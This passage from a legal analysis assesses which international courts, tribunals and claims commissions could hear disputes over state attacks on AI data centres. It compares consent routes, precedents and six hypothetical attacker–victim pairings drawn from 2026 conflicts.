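The closest precedent is Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power stations and electricity grid. In March and June 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over missile strikes between October 2022 and March 2023. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the suspected crimes include attacks on civilian objects and excessive harm to civilians. Russia has never been a member of the ICC, so the warrants rest on Ukraine's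 acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. But those strikes were part of a five-month campaign, and the ICC takes only sufficiently grave cases. A prosecutor might decide that wrecking one server hall, with no casualties, was not grave enough.

A conviction would do little for the owner. The judges can order a convicted person to pay reparations, but their rules recognise an organisation as a victim only if the damaged property served purposes such as education, science or charity. Sharif University could qualify as a victim over its computing centre, but Amazon probably could not.

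### Why aggression is different

Aggression is the crime that best fits a struck state's complaint. It means planning or launching an attack that manifestly violates the UN Charter, and only people who control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The definition lists bombardment of another state's territory, but a strike on a single building might not have the "character, gravity and scale" of a manifest violation.

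Even a large attack would usually fall outside the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over aggression. Under Article 15*bis* of the Rome Statute, the court cannot try a non-member's nationals for aggression, even if the attack hits a member's territory. If China bombed every data centre in Germany, the court could try Chinese commanders for war crimes but not China's leaders for starting the war. The article also excludes aggression on a non-member's territory, so the court could not use it to try Iran's leaders for attacking the UAE. Only a Security Council referral avoids these limits.

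The exclusion was part of the compromise that members reached at Kampala, Uganda, in 2010. There is a serious argument for it. A war-crimes trial examines what an individual did, but to convict a leader of aggression, judges must find that the state itself broke the ban on force, and that state has not consented to a ruling. The ICJ declined to judge Indonesia's conduct in its absence for a similar reason. The objection is that the rule leaves a member without this protection when its attacker has refused to join. Ukraine faced this problem after Russia's invasion, and in June 2025 it agreed with the Council of Europe to create a special tribunal for aggression.

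Membership does not always expose a country's leaders to prosecution for aggression either. Only 49 of the court's 125 members had ratified the amendments on aggression by July 2025, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025). Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Finland had ratified them, but Britain, France and Japan had not. Under a decision that members took in 2017, the court cannot try nationals of a member that has not ratified for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. If British forces bombed a data centre in Ireland, the court could not try Britain's leaders for aggression without such a referral, and the same limit would apply to China's leaders.

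In April 2025 Germany, Costa Rica, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed an amendment that would let the International Criminal Court act if either the state attacked or the accused person's own state had ratified the rules on aggression. Germany's ratification would be enough for the court to try Chinese leaders for bombing German data centres. A state that had not ratified could accept jurisdiction by declaration, so the UAE could accept it over an attack on its territory.

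The members met in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025 and did not adopt the amendment. They agreed by consensus to take stock at a two-day meeting in 2027 and to reconsider the amendment at a special session in 2029. GIPA's *Outcome of the Special Session*, an account by campaigners for the amendment, blames France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan for blocking progress. For at least the next few years, the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran can attack a foreign AI facility without risking a trial for aggression at this court, unless the Security Council refers the case.

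## Consent given after the strike

An attacking state that had not accepted any court's jurisdiction when it struck can still do so afterwards. It can sign an agreement with the struck state, accept that state's invitation to have the case heard, or act in a way that leaves no doubt that it consents. After wars, governments have sometimes set up special bodies to decide claims instead, and these have decided far more cases about damaged property than the ICJ has.

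### A special agreement

States mostly use special agreements to send border disputes to a court, but they could also use one for a bombing. Because both sides draft the questions, the attacker can insist on leaving some out. A government that was willing to pay for a destroyed data centre, but did not want judges to call it an aggressor, could agree to ask the court only how much the building and its contents were worth.

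The best precedent for covert sabotage is a dispute that went to the UN Secretary-General instead of a court. On 10 July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. France denied involvement for weeks, but New Zealand's police had caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. France wanted them back, and New Zealand wanted an apology, compensation and an end to French pressure on its exports.

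France and New Zealand agreed to accept whatever the UN Secretary-General decided. In July 1986 he told France to apologise and pay $7 million, and told New Zealand to hand over the agents for three years' confinement on a French island in the Pacific. France also agreed to arbitration with Greenpeace, which won about $8 million in 1987. Holding the agents gave New Zealand something to bargain with. A government that had arrested the people who burned down its data centre would be in a similar position, but one that had found only malware would not.

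### An invitation to the attacker

A struck state can also file a case at the ICJ before the accused state has consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Under Article 38(5) of the Court's Rules, the Court sends the application to the accused state but does not put the case on its list or take any other action unless that state consents. The claimant therefore cannot obtain provisional measures in the meantime.

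The judges adopted this rule in 1978. In the 1950s the United States had filed several cases against the Soviet Union, Hungary and Czechoslovakia over incidents involving American aircraft, knowing that none of the three had consented. The Court listed each case, waited for the state to refuse, and removed the case from its list. States still usually refuse. In 2014 the Marshall Islands invited the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea to defend their nuclear policies, and none agreed.

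France has accepted two invitations, from the Republic of the Congo in 2003 and from Djibouti in 2006. Djibouti complained that France would not share its file on the death of a French judge in Djibouti, and that a French investigator had summoned Djibouti's president as a witness. France consented "strictly within the limits of the claims" in Djibouti's application. In 2008 the Court therefore refused to consider arrest warrants that France had issued after Djibouti filed. It found that France had broken a treaty by not giving its reasons for withholding the file, but awarded no money.

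An attacker could limit its consent in the same way. If the UAE invited Iran to answer for the drones of 1 March and Iran agreed on the same terms as France, a strike after the filing date would probably fall outside the case. The UAE would still lose little by inviting Iran, and a refusal would at least be public.

### What Albania did in the Corfu Channel case

Britain had no agreement with Albania to take disputes to the ICJ when mines damaged two British destroyers in October 1946. It took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution blaming Albania. On 9 April 1947 the Council instead recommended that both governments take the dispute to the ICJ. Britain filed the case alone in May, arguing that the recommendation obliged Albania to appear.

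In a letter of 2 July, Albania complained that Britain should not have filed alone, but said it fully accepted the recommendation and was prepared to appear despite the irregularity. It then objected to the Court's jurisdiction in December. In March 1948 the judges rejected the objection by fifteen votes to one, because they considered the letter a "voluntary and indisputable acceptance". They did not need to decide whether a recommendation binds anyone, but seven of them added that it does not.

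Few attackers would repeat Albania's mistake, because states' lawyers now write in their first letter that they appear only to object, as Rwanda did. The Security Council route is still open. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a recommendation of this kind, so a permanent member that had bombed a data centre should not be able to veto one. But members often ignore this rule, and the attacker would still have to accept the recommendation.

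### Why an attacker might agree

Albania also won a ruling against Britain. On the day it lost its objection, it signed a special agreement with Britain that added a question about the British navy's unauthorized minesweeping in Albanian waters in November 1946. The judges unanimously held that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, although they also held Albania responsible for the explosions.

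Albania then argued that the agreement let the Court decide whether it owed compensation, but not how much. The judges disagreed and set the sum at £843,947. To prevent this dispute, a struck state should make sure the agreement says that the Court can set the amount.

A government may also consent because it believes its own account. In October 1904 Russian warships fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, killing two fishermen. The Russian admiral insisted that Japanese torpedo boats had been among the trawlers, and Russia agreed to an inquiry by five admirals from different countries. They found that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid about £65,000. A state whose officers had honestly mistaken a commercial data centre for a military one might take the same risk, but it would be less likely to if its evidence came from spies.

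Iran and the Gulf states each have claims against the other. On 13 November 2026 the secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, asked the Security Council to require full compensation from Iran for more than 7,000 missiles and drones. Two days later Iran's foreign ministry replied that states that had helped the aggressors could not demand reparations and that Iran was owed them instead, according to Xinhua's *Iran rejects Gulf states' compensation demands* (2026). These claims could form the basis of an agreement like Albania's, with one question about the strikes and another about the alleged help.

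But Iran would get less from it than Albania did. The judges in Albania's case could examine the British minesweeping because Britain was in court. A court hearing Iran's case could not easily decide whether the UAE had aided American aggression without first judging the United States, which would be absent. The UAE also denies the premise, having said in January 2026 that nobody would use its territory, waters or airspace to attack Iran (The National, 2026).

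### Paying to end a case

Some attackers would rather pay than receive a judgment. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said the ship's crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. Iran sued at the ICJ in May 1989, relying on the aviation conventions and later also on the 1955 treaty of amity.

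The United States objected to the Court's jurisdiction in 1991. The judges planned a hearing for September 1994, but both governments asked to postpone it, and the two countries settled in February 1996. The United States expressed deep regret without admitting liability and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. Another $70 million covered other claims between the two countries.

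Iran obtained this money before the judges had decided whether they could hear the case. A state with a plausible but doubtful treaty claim may therefore have reason to file after a strike. But the payments compensated families, and a government that regrets a death may feel no pressure to pay for an empty server hall.

### Claims bodies for three wars

| Body | How the accused state consented | Who could claim | Awarded | Paid |
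|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Compensation Commission, for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms that the Security Council had imposed | Governments, companies and individuals, but generally not Iraqis | $52.4 billion, out of $352.5 billion claimed | All of it, by January 2022 |
| Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission | Both states agreed in their peace treaty of December 2000 | The two governments, for themselves and their nationals | $163.5 million to Eritrea and its nationals; $174 million to Ethiopia | Apparently nothing |
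| International Claims Commission for Ukraine | Russia has not consented | Individuals, companies and Ukrainian public bodies | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

The commission for Kuwait would have suited the owner of a data centre best. The Security Council had already declared Iraq liable for direct losses from the invasion, so claimants had to prove only their loss, its value and its cause. They did not have to show who had fired, because the rules covered military operations "by either side". Under such a rule, a claimant in Bahrain would not have to prove whose weapon caused the damage on 1 March, some of which may have come from interceptor debris. The commission also accepted claims for Iraqi missile attacks on Israel, even though Iraq never invaded Israel.

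The UN Compensation Commission also compensated businesses for interrupted operations. Its largest award, $14.7 billion, went to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation for lost oil production and sales. Lost data would have been harder to claim for, because the commission's rules on business losses dealt with contracts, physical assets and income-producing property. The owner of a deleted dataset would probably have had to claim it as part of a business with a record of earnings. An AI laboratory with no sales would have needed a rule that valued data by the cost of replacing it.

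The Council could impose those terms because a coalition had just defeated Iraq and no permanent member used its veto. A similar body for strikes by the United States, China or Russia is close to impossible.

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought from 1998 to 2000 and then brought claims against each other before a commission. It could hear claims about breaches of international law connected with the war, mainly of the laws of war. One claim concerned a power station at Hirgigo in Eritrea, which Ethiopian aircraft bombed in May 2000 while its builders were still testing it. In 2005 a majority of the commissioners, with the president dissenting, held that the station was a lawful target because it would have supplied a port and naval base. Eritrea received no compensation for the bombing.

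That ruling suggests that the owner of a data centre with a military customer could lose a claim, even if the centre has not opened. To succeed, the owner would have needed the commission's mandate to cover all damage from an unlawful war, whether or not each target was lawful. The commissioners held that Eritrea had started the war illegally and ordered it to pay for some of the resulting harm, but they interpreted this liability narrowly. The governments could also bring claims only for their own people and companies, so a foreign owner such as Amazon would have had to rely on a local subsidiary.

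### Ukraine's commission without Russia

Governments are building a claims body for Ukraine that Russia, the accused state, has not joined. Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine* explains that they avoided the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and chose the Council of Europe to host the body. The Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025.

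The convention avoids the need for Russia's consent by creating a commission that is weaker than a court. This "administrative body" treats Russia as responsible for the damage its unlawful acts caused and decides what each claim is worth. Its decisions are final for its members, but nobody can enforce them in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly allows it. Russia may join only if it accepts responsibility and promises to pay the awards or some other sum that Ukraine accepts. The other members do not have to fund the awards. An award will therefore be closer to an official valuation than to a judgment against Russia, at least until Russia joins or the members create a fund.

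The commission does not exist yet. By 1 October 2026, 40 states and the European Union had signed the convention, but only nine of those states and the EU had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). To take effect, the convention needs 25 ratifications from signatories that together account for at least half the 2025 budget of the existing Register of Damage. About ten more countries have told Ukraine they will ratify soon, which would still leave it about five short. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived this month, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

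*Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the Register has been collecting claims since April 2024 and had 210,000 by late November. Companies have been able to claim for infrastructure and other assets since April 2026. Claimants do not have to be Ukrainian, because the convention covers "all natural and legal persons concerned". An American company, for example, could claim for servers that a missile destroyed in Kyiv. The damage must have occurred on or after 24 February 2022 and, for a building, inside Ukraine's borders. A Ukrainian company could not claim for servers that Russian malware destroyed in Frankfurt.

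Lost data fits this system better than it fitted the one for Kuwait. The Register of Damage for Ukraine's *C3.1 Damage, Destruction or Loss of Assets* counts intangible property as an asset if the company's financial statements would record it. A purchased dataset would normally qualify. A half-trained model might not, because accounting rules often treat research as an expense rather than an asset. The owner could still try to recover the cost of retraining it, since the category also covers lost profits and "other direct costs".

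The loss of those profits must result from damage to an asset. If Russia hit the power grid and an undamaged data centre lost a week's business, the owner would have to claim under a separate category for other economic losses. Bereziuk's *A category for businesses will appear in the International Register of Damage* describes this category as an umbrella for harm that fits nowhere else. The convention does not limit claims to particular weapons, so the malware claim might succeed if the servers were in Ukraine.

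### Claims after the war with Iran

By early December 2026 nobody appears to have formally proposed a joint claims body for the Iran war, although almost every government involved wants money:

- The UAE announced a national committee in May to document the attacks and support legal action, according to Aaj News' *UAE to document Iran attacks to support legal bid* (2026).
- Iran's UN ambassador demanded full compensation from six Gulf states, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran demands Gulf states pay compensation for war damage* (2026).
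- Iran made total compensation a condition of reopening the Strait of Hormuz in August, according to Fortune's *Iran issues long list of steep demands the U.S. must satisfy* (2026).
- Iranian courts are demanding $290 billion from the United States for strikes and decades of sanctions, according to Gulf News' *Iran seeks $290 billion in damages against the US*.

The commission between Eritrea and Ethiopia is the most realistic model, because both sides have claims and neither has surrendered. Iran's proposals have been one-sided. bne IntelliNews' *UAE demands Iran be held 'fully liable' for damages* notes that Iran's ten-point plan in April asked the United States for compensation but offered the Gulf states none. If the two sides negotiated a commission, the Gulf states would need to insist that it cover foreign-owned companies, intangible assets and damage from interceptors. Otherwise,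 much of the loss at the Amazon sites could fall outside it.

The Gulf states might also receive money without going through a commission. The Jerusalem Post's *US to use Iranian assets for Gulf damage repairs* reports an American plan to pay for repairs out of Iranian assets. Iran's 2023 declaration accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about the immunity of state property, but Iran could not use it to challenge the plan, because the United States has not accepted that jurisdiction in return.

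Iran could try one older agreement with the United States. In January 1981 the two countries ended the embassy hostage crisis with accords that created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, which has awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. Private claims had to exist by the date of the accords, so the tribunal cannot hear Amazon's claim. But either government may still bring a dispute about the accords themselves, which include a US pledge not to intervene "politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs".

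Iran could argue that an American strike on Sharif University broke that pledge. The United States would reply that the pledge covers interference in Iran's politics, not combat between two states. Iran filed a claim under the same pledge in 1996, over covert action and sanctions, and the tribunal does not seem to have ruled on it. Iran could make the argument about a strike without new consent from Washington, but it is uncertain whether it would succeed.

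## Six strikes tested against every route

In the results below, a route is *open* if the attacker has already consented to jurisdiction and the claim plainly fits that consent, though the claimant can still lose the case. It is *arguable* if the claimant would first have to win a real dispute over jurisdiction, and *closed* if there is no consent to rely on.

### Iran and an American-owned data centre in the Gulf

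Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has an open route against Iran. The optional clause is closed because Iran accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction under it only for disputes about immunity, and the law of the sea is closed because Iran has not ratified UNCLOS. The Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf states in Resolution 2817, according to bne IntelliNews, but an international court would still need Iran's consent to hear a case.

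A claim under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation is arguable because Iranian drones entered Gulf airspace without permission. Bahrain could add the July attack to its complaint. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran said it had used cruise missiles, which fly on wings as drones do. The whole complaint could fail if Russia's pending argument about wartime succeeds.

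Amazon, the owner, is better placed than either government because it could start arbitration against Bahrain under the country's investment treaty with the United States. Its Gulf sites were part of a $5.3 billion investment in the region, according to Leeds Beckett University. However, its claim over the first strike, in early March, is weak.

Amazon has no such treaty with the UAE, but another owner might. The British operator Pure DC paused its investments in the region after damage to one of its UAE sites, according to SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut. If a British company owns that site, it could try a claim under Britain's treaty with the UAE, but it would have to show that the UAE neglected some reasonable precaution and prove its own nationality. UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates* includes a port claim by Hussein Soufraki, who lost because the arbitrators found that he was no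 longer Italian.

If Iran had sent arsonists or malware instead of drones, the aviation route would be unavailable too, because no Iranian aircraft would have crossed the border. But Amazon's claim against Bahrain might be stronger. A guard can stop an arsonist, so a tribunal is more likely to blame a state for leaving a gate unguarded than for failing to stop a missile.

### The United States or Israel and a site in Iran

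Iran Daily, a state-run newspaper, printed the view that Iran's options against the United States at the ICJ are "limited but not nonexistent". That is about right. Iran cannot use the optional clause because the United States has no declaration under it, and it has been unable to bring new claims under the friendship treaty since October 2019.

Iran still has a live case under that treaty. It sued in July 2018 over renewed American sanctions, and Just Security points out that ending the treaty did not affect claims already filed. In October 2018 the judges ordered both states not to aggravate the dispute. Iran could argue that bombing Sharif University broke this order, just as Ukraine persuaded the judges that Russia's invasion had broken an earlier one. The United States would reply that the dispute is about sanctions and the war is about something else. That is a good reply, because Ukraine's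 case had concerned fighting in the same region from the start, so Iran's route is only barely arguable.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal is a more serious option, and Iran is already using it. Its petition over the twelve-day war of June 2025 was registered in February 2026, according to the news outlet The New Region. Iran wants an order to stop American interference, guarantees against repetition and full compensation. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*, an analysis by London barristers, explains that the petition is not too late because the January 1982 deadline applied only to other kinds of claim.

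Iran relies on the American pledge not to intervene in its internal affairs. Doughty Street Chambers expects the United States to argue, as it did against Iran's 1996 claim, that the pledge was a political commitment with no legal force and that American actions concerned international security rather than Iran's internal affairs. The second argument is harder to make about the 2026 war because the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, as Gulf News reports. A strike on a university's servers looks much less like interference in how Iran is governed, so Iran would do better to present it as part of a larger campaign.

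Both countries also joined, without reservations, a convention on crimes against diplomats and other protected officials. EJIL: Talk!'s *Threat of ICJ Claim Based on Soleimani Assassination* considers it as a way to sue over the American drone strike that killed General Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad in 2020. The convention would matter for a data centre only if the strike killed a protected visitor, such as a foreign diplomat on a tour.

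Iran has fewer options against Israel, which is not a party to the accords. It could arguably invoke the Chicago Convention if Israeli aircraft entered its airspace, though there is the same doubt about whether the convention applies in wartime. Iran's options over the Bank Sepah building therefore depend on which of the two attackers fired the missile, which is unclear. UWE Bristol's *US-Israeli attack against Iran* notes that none of the three states belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept that court's jurisdiction over war crimes, but this would expose its own officers to prosecution.

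After covert sabotage, Iran would have no route to a court against Israel. It could still go to the tribunal against the United States, because the American pledge covers indirect as well as direct intervention, but it would have difficulty proving who was responsible. The Stuxnet malware wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, and the two suspected governments, the United States and Israel, have never admitted responsibility.

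Sharif University is Iranian, so it has no treaty claim of its own. A Chinese company with a data centre in Tehran could bring a claim under China's investment treaty with Iran, but only against Iran, which could not reasonably have been expected to stop the American air force.

### The United States and China

The results are almost the same whether the United States strikes China or China strikes the United States. Neither state has a declaration under the optional clause, and both have opted out of the court clauses in the terrorism conventions, so neither route is available. The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, and its only friendship treaty with China is the one it now applies to Taiwan.

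That leaves the Chicago Convention, under which a case could be argued if a bomber or drone crosses the border, but not if the weapon is a ballistic missile. Both countries also belong to the World Trade Organization, whose panels can hear a case without further consent. But the panels rule on how governments regulate trade, and a member may take action it considers necessary for its essential security in wartime or an international emergency.

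Neither government could easily sue an ally that had helped. If American aircraft flew from Okinawa to bomb a data centre near Shanghai, China would have to accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction and then wait twelve months before suing Japan, and other states could sue China in the meantime.

The United States and China have settled a bombing without a court. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the United States said it had used an outdated map. That year it agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. A mistaken strike on a data centre might end the same way, but a deliberate one probably would not, because the attacker would have to apologise for something it had meant to do.

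If Chinese or American agents corrupted the other side's training run, no aircraft would cross a border, so the last route would be unavailable. The two leading AI powers could therefore not sue each other in any court over the sort of attack that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect between AI rivals.

American and Chinese owners have no investment treaty protecting them in each other's countries, but some owners from elsewhere do. A German company whose data centre near Shanghai was hit could claim against China under the 2003 treaty between Germany and China if Chinese officials had ignored a warning. The Japanese owner of a site hit in Virginia would have to persuade Japan's government to sue the United States under the two countries' friendship treaty for failing to protect the site.

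### China and a site in Taiwan

Taiwan has no route of its own against China. It cannot bring a case before the ICJ because it is not a party to the court's Statute, and it cannot go to the ICAO Council because it is not a member of ICAO. It cannot use arbitration under UNCLOS because it is not a party to that convention. It probably cannot accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction either, since only a state can do so and most of the court's members do not recognise Taiwan as one.

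Other states could bring small parts of the case. If a Chinese ship cut a data cable between Taiwan and Japan on the high seas, Japan could start arbitration, and China would say that the ship was engaged in military activity. Nobody could use Japan's claim to get a ruling on the bombing of a data centre in Taipei.

A foreign owner might eventually have more rights than the government in Taipei. If a German company owned the data centre, the relevant treaty would be the one between China and Germany, which protects German investments in Chinese territory. China says that territory includes Taiwan. The arbitrators in the Crimean cases relied on Russia's control of Crimea as well as its claim to it, so a missile from the mainland would not be enough for the treaty to apply. But if China occupied the island and then seized the building, the German company could invoke the treaty by relying on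 China's own claim to sovereignty, while a Taiwanese owner would have no such treaty to invoke.

Covert sabotage doesn't change Taiwan's international legal options, but it can allow Taiwan to prosecute someone in its own courts. In June 2025 a court in Tainan sentenced the Chinese captain of a Togo-flagged ship, the *Hong Tai 58*, to three years in prison for damaging a cable off Taiwan's coast. The conviction did not establish that the Chinese government was responsible.

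### Russia and a site in Finland or Ireland

Finland or Ireland may have a better case against Russia after covert sabotage than after a missile strike. If Russian forces fired on a data centre near Helsinki or Dublin, the victim state could not use the optional clause, because Russia has made no declaration under it. Nor could it use the Terrorist Bombings Convention, which excludes armed forces, or the European Court of Human Rights, because Russia's obligations ended in September 2022. It could arguably use the Chicago Convention if Russia attacked with drones. The International Criminal Court could prosecute Russian officers for war crimes because Finland and Ireland are both members, but it could not prosecute them for aggression.

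If Russian officers hired local criminals to burn the building down, there would be an arguable case under the Terrorist Bombings Convention. Russia accepts the convention's court clause, and neither Finland nor Ireland appears to have opted out. Even then, the victim should not expect compensation. Peacetime arson would not normally be a war crime, so the International Criminal Court would not be an available route.

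A malware strike is harder to bring to court because malware is neither explosive nor incendiary. The UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, might eventually help, because it covers damage to computer systems and has a provision for taking disputes to the ICJ. But it takes effect only after 40 ratifications, and states can opt out of the provision on disputes. Until it takes effect, a struck state could sue over malware only by suing a state that had accepted the ICJ's optional clause and had knowingly let the attackers work from its territory.

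The owner's options depend on which country it chose. Ireland appears to have no bilateral investment treaty in force, so a foreign owner in Dublin would have to rely on its home government. If the owner were American, the United States could try to sue Ireland under their 1950 friendship treaty. Finland has investment treaties, including one with China from 2004, so a Chinese owner could bring a claim against Finland if the police had ignored a warning about the arsonists. Finland could not recover its own losses from Russia as directly.

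### Britain and a site in Sweden

Britain's declaration excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members, but Sweden has never been one. The British text in the Dutch Treaty Database contains no exclusion for military operations, and the Swedish text excludes only disputes about events before April 1957. Britain could invoke Sweden's exclusion too, but it would not cover a strike today. The optional clause is still only an arguable route, because Sweden must give six months' notice and Britain can rewrite its declaration during that time.

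Sweden has a second route that most states in its position lack, because it and Britain both belong to the 1957 European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes. That route is open unless Britain has also attached its notice condition to that treaty. If the data centre had been in Osaka, Japan would have had to rely on the optional clause and hope that Britain left its declaration unchanged.

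The International Criminal Court could prosecute British officers for war crimes, since both countries belong to it. At the European Court of Human Rights, Britain would probably defeat a claim over a single missile, but a claim over agents who entered the building, or over malware run from Britain, is arguable.

The Strasbourg route is also open to the owner itself, whatever its nationality. This could matter a great deal between allies. The Swedish government might prefer to settle a sabotage claim quietly with Britain, but it could not stop the company from bringing its own case after trying the British courts.

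### Who has sued over the strikes of 2026

By early December 2026, no state or company appears to have publicly filed or announced an international claim specifically about the attacks on data centres. Several broader claims might come to include those attacks.

Iran has gone furthest. On 22 November its vice-president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said that a second complaint to the Claims Tribunal was nearly ready, according to Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states* (2026). The complaint is about the offensive that began in February. If it covers the whole war, it could include Sharif University and perhaps the other computing sites in Tehran. Hickey and colleagues recount that US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres there on 5 March. According to SMEX, one data centre hit during the war reportedly had links to the Revolutionary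 Guards, which would make it an awkward example for Iran to choose.

Hassan Abdolianpour, a judiciary official, added that Jordan and several Gulf states faced claims in Iranian and "international" courts. Israel National News does not name the international courts, and it is hard to think of one that could hear the claims.

The Gulf states have demanded money without suing. According to Dunya News' *GCC calls on UN to hold Iran responsible for Gulf attacks* (2026), the secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council complained to the Security Council in November of attacks on airports, seaports, oil and gas facilities, power plants and homes, a list that does not include data centres.

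Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that Amazon has told its customers to move their work elsewhere. Amazon has announced no claim against Bahrain, and it may not want to bring one, because it needs the goodwill of Gulf governments for its remaining sites and its case is uncertain. A company could also have begun arbitration without announcing it. ICSID publishes the cases it registers, but arbitration under other rules can stay confidential.

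Any large payment is more likely to come from a peace deal. The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June included a plan for at least $300 billion towards Iran's reconstruction and development, according to Gulf News.

### Weeks for an interim order, years for a judgment

A claimant can ask the ICJ for provisional measures on the day it files its case. It must show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, that the measures would protect those rights, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

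The last condition is hard to meet after a facility has burnt down, because no order can protect servers that are already gone. The claimant has to show that another strike is likely and that money would not make up for the damage. In Iran's sanctions case, the judges protected trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety parts, where lives were at stake, but did not order relief for most of the economic harm. A government asking for an order should therefore stress the hospitals that depend on its remaining data centres, and perhaps any trained model that exists in only one place.

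The court's initial finding that it has jurisdiction can turn out to be wrong. Georgia won an interim order against Russia but later lost the case on jurisdiction. If the respondent raises preliminary objections, the judges normally stop work on the merits until they have ruled on those objections, which takes a year or more.

| Case | Filed | Interim order | Ruling on jurisdiction | Judgment on the merits |
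|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua against the United States | 9 April 1984 | 10 May 1984 | 26 November 1984 | 27 June 1986 |
| Iran against the United States, over sanctions | 16 July 2018 | 3 October 2018 | 3 February 2021 | Still pending |
| Ukraine against Russia, over genocide | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 2 February 2024 | Still pending |

Nicaragua's case was unusually quick, partly because the United States stopped taking part, but it still took more than two years. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, before the judges had set any compensation.

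A lead in AI can disappear much faster than that. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability four months later. A government that destroyed a rival's main data centre could gain those four months, and several more, before the judges had decided whether they could hear the case. Compensation might later pay for the building but would not restore the rival's position.

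Only an interim order would arrive in time to affect the race, and most of the six victims could not get one quickly. After an arson attack, Finland would first have to go through the negotiation and arbitration steps that took Ukraine about two and a half years. Iran could ask the Claims Tribunal for interim measures, but Doughty Street Chambers warns that the request may take years, because the tribunal takes its cases in order and has not yet decided the one from 1996. Among the victims of attacks on buildings on land, only Sweden could realistically hope for an order within weeks, by bringing a case against Britain under the European convention.

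Private arbitration is no quicker. The owner of the Sri Lankan shrimp farm received its award in June 1990, almost three and a half years after the attack.

The table names the attacker first. It leaves out consent given after the strike, which is possible in principle for every pair.

| Route | Iran and the UAE or Bahrain | US or Israel and Iran | US and China, either way | China and Taiwan | Russia and Finland or Ireland | Britain and Sweden |
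|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional clause | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Arguable |
| Treaty clause, after an air or drone strike | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Closed | Arguable | Probably open |
| Treaty clause, after covert sabotage | Closed | Arguable against the US, closed against Israel | Closed | Closed | Arguable for arson, closed for malware | Probably open |
| Law of the sea, for a building on land | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
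| Suing a state that helped | Closed | Closed | Closed for now | Closed | Arguable | Arguable |
| European Court of Human Rights | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Arguable, mainly for sabotage |
| War-crimes trial after an open strike | If the struck state accepts the court | If Iran accepts the court | If the struck state accepts the court | Probably closed | Open | Open |
| Foreign owner's own claim | Open against Bahrain, arguable against the UAE | Some owners, against Iran | Some owners, against China | Arguable if China occupies the island | Some owners, against Finland | Arguable against Britain in Strasbourg |
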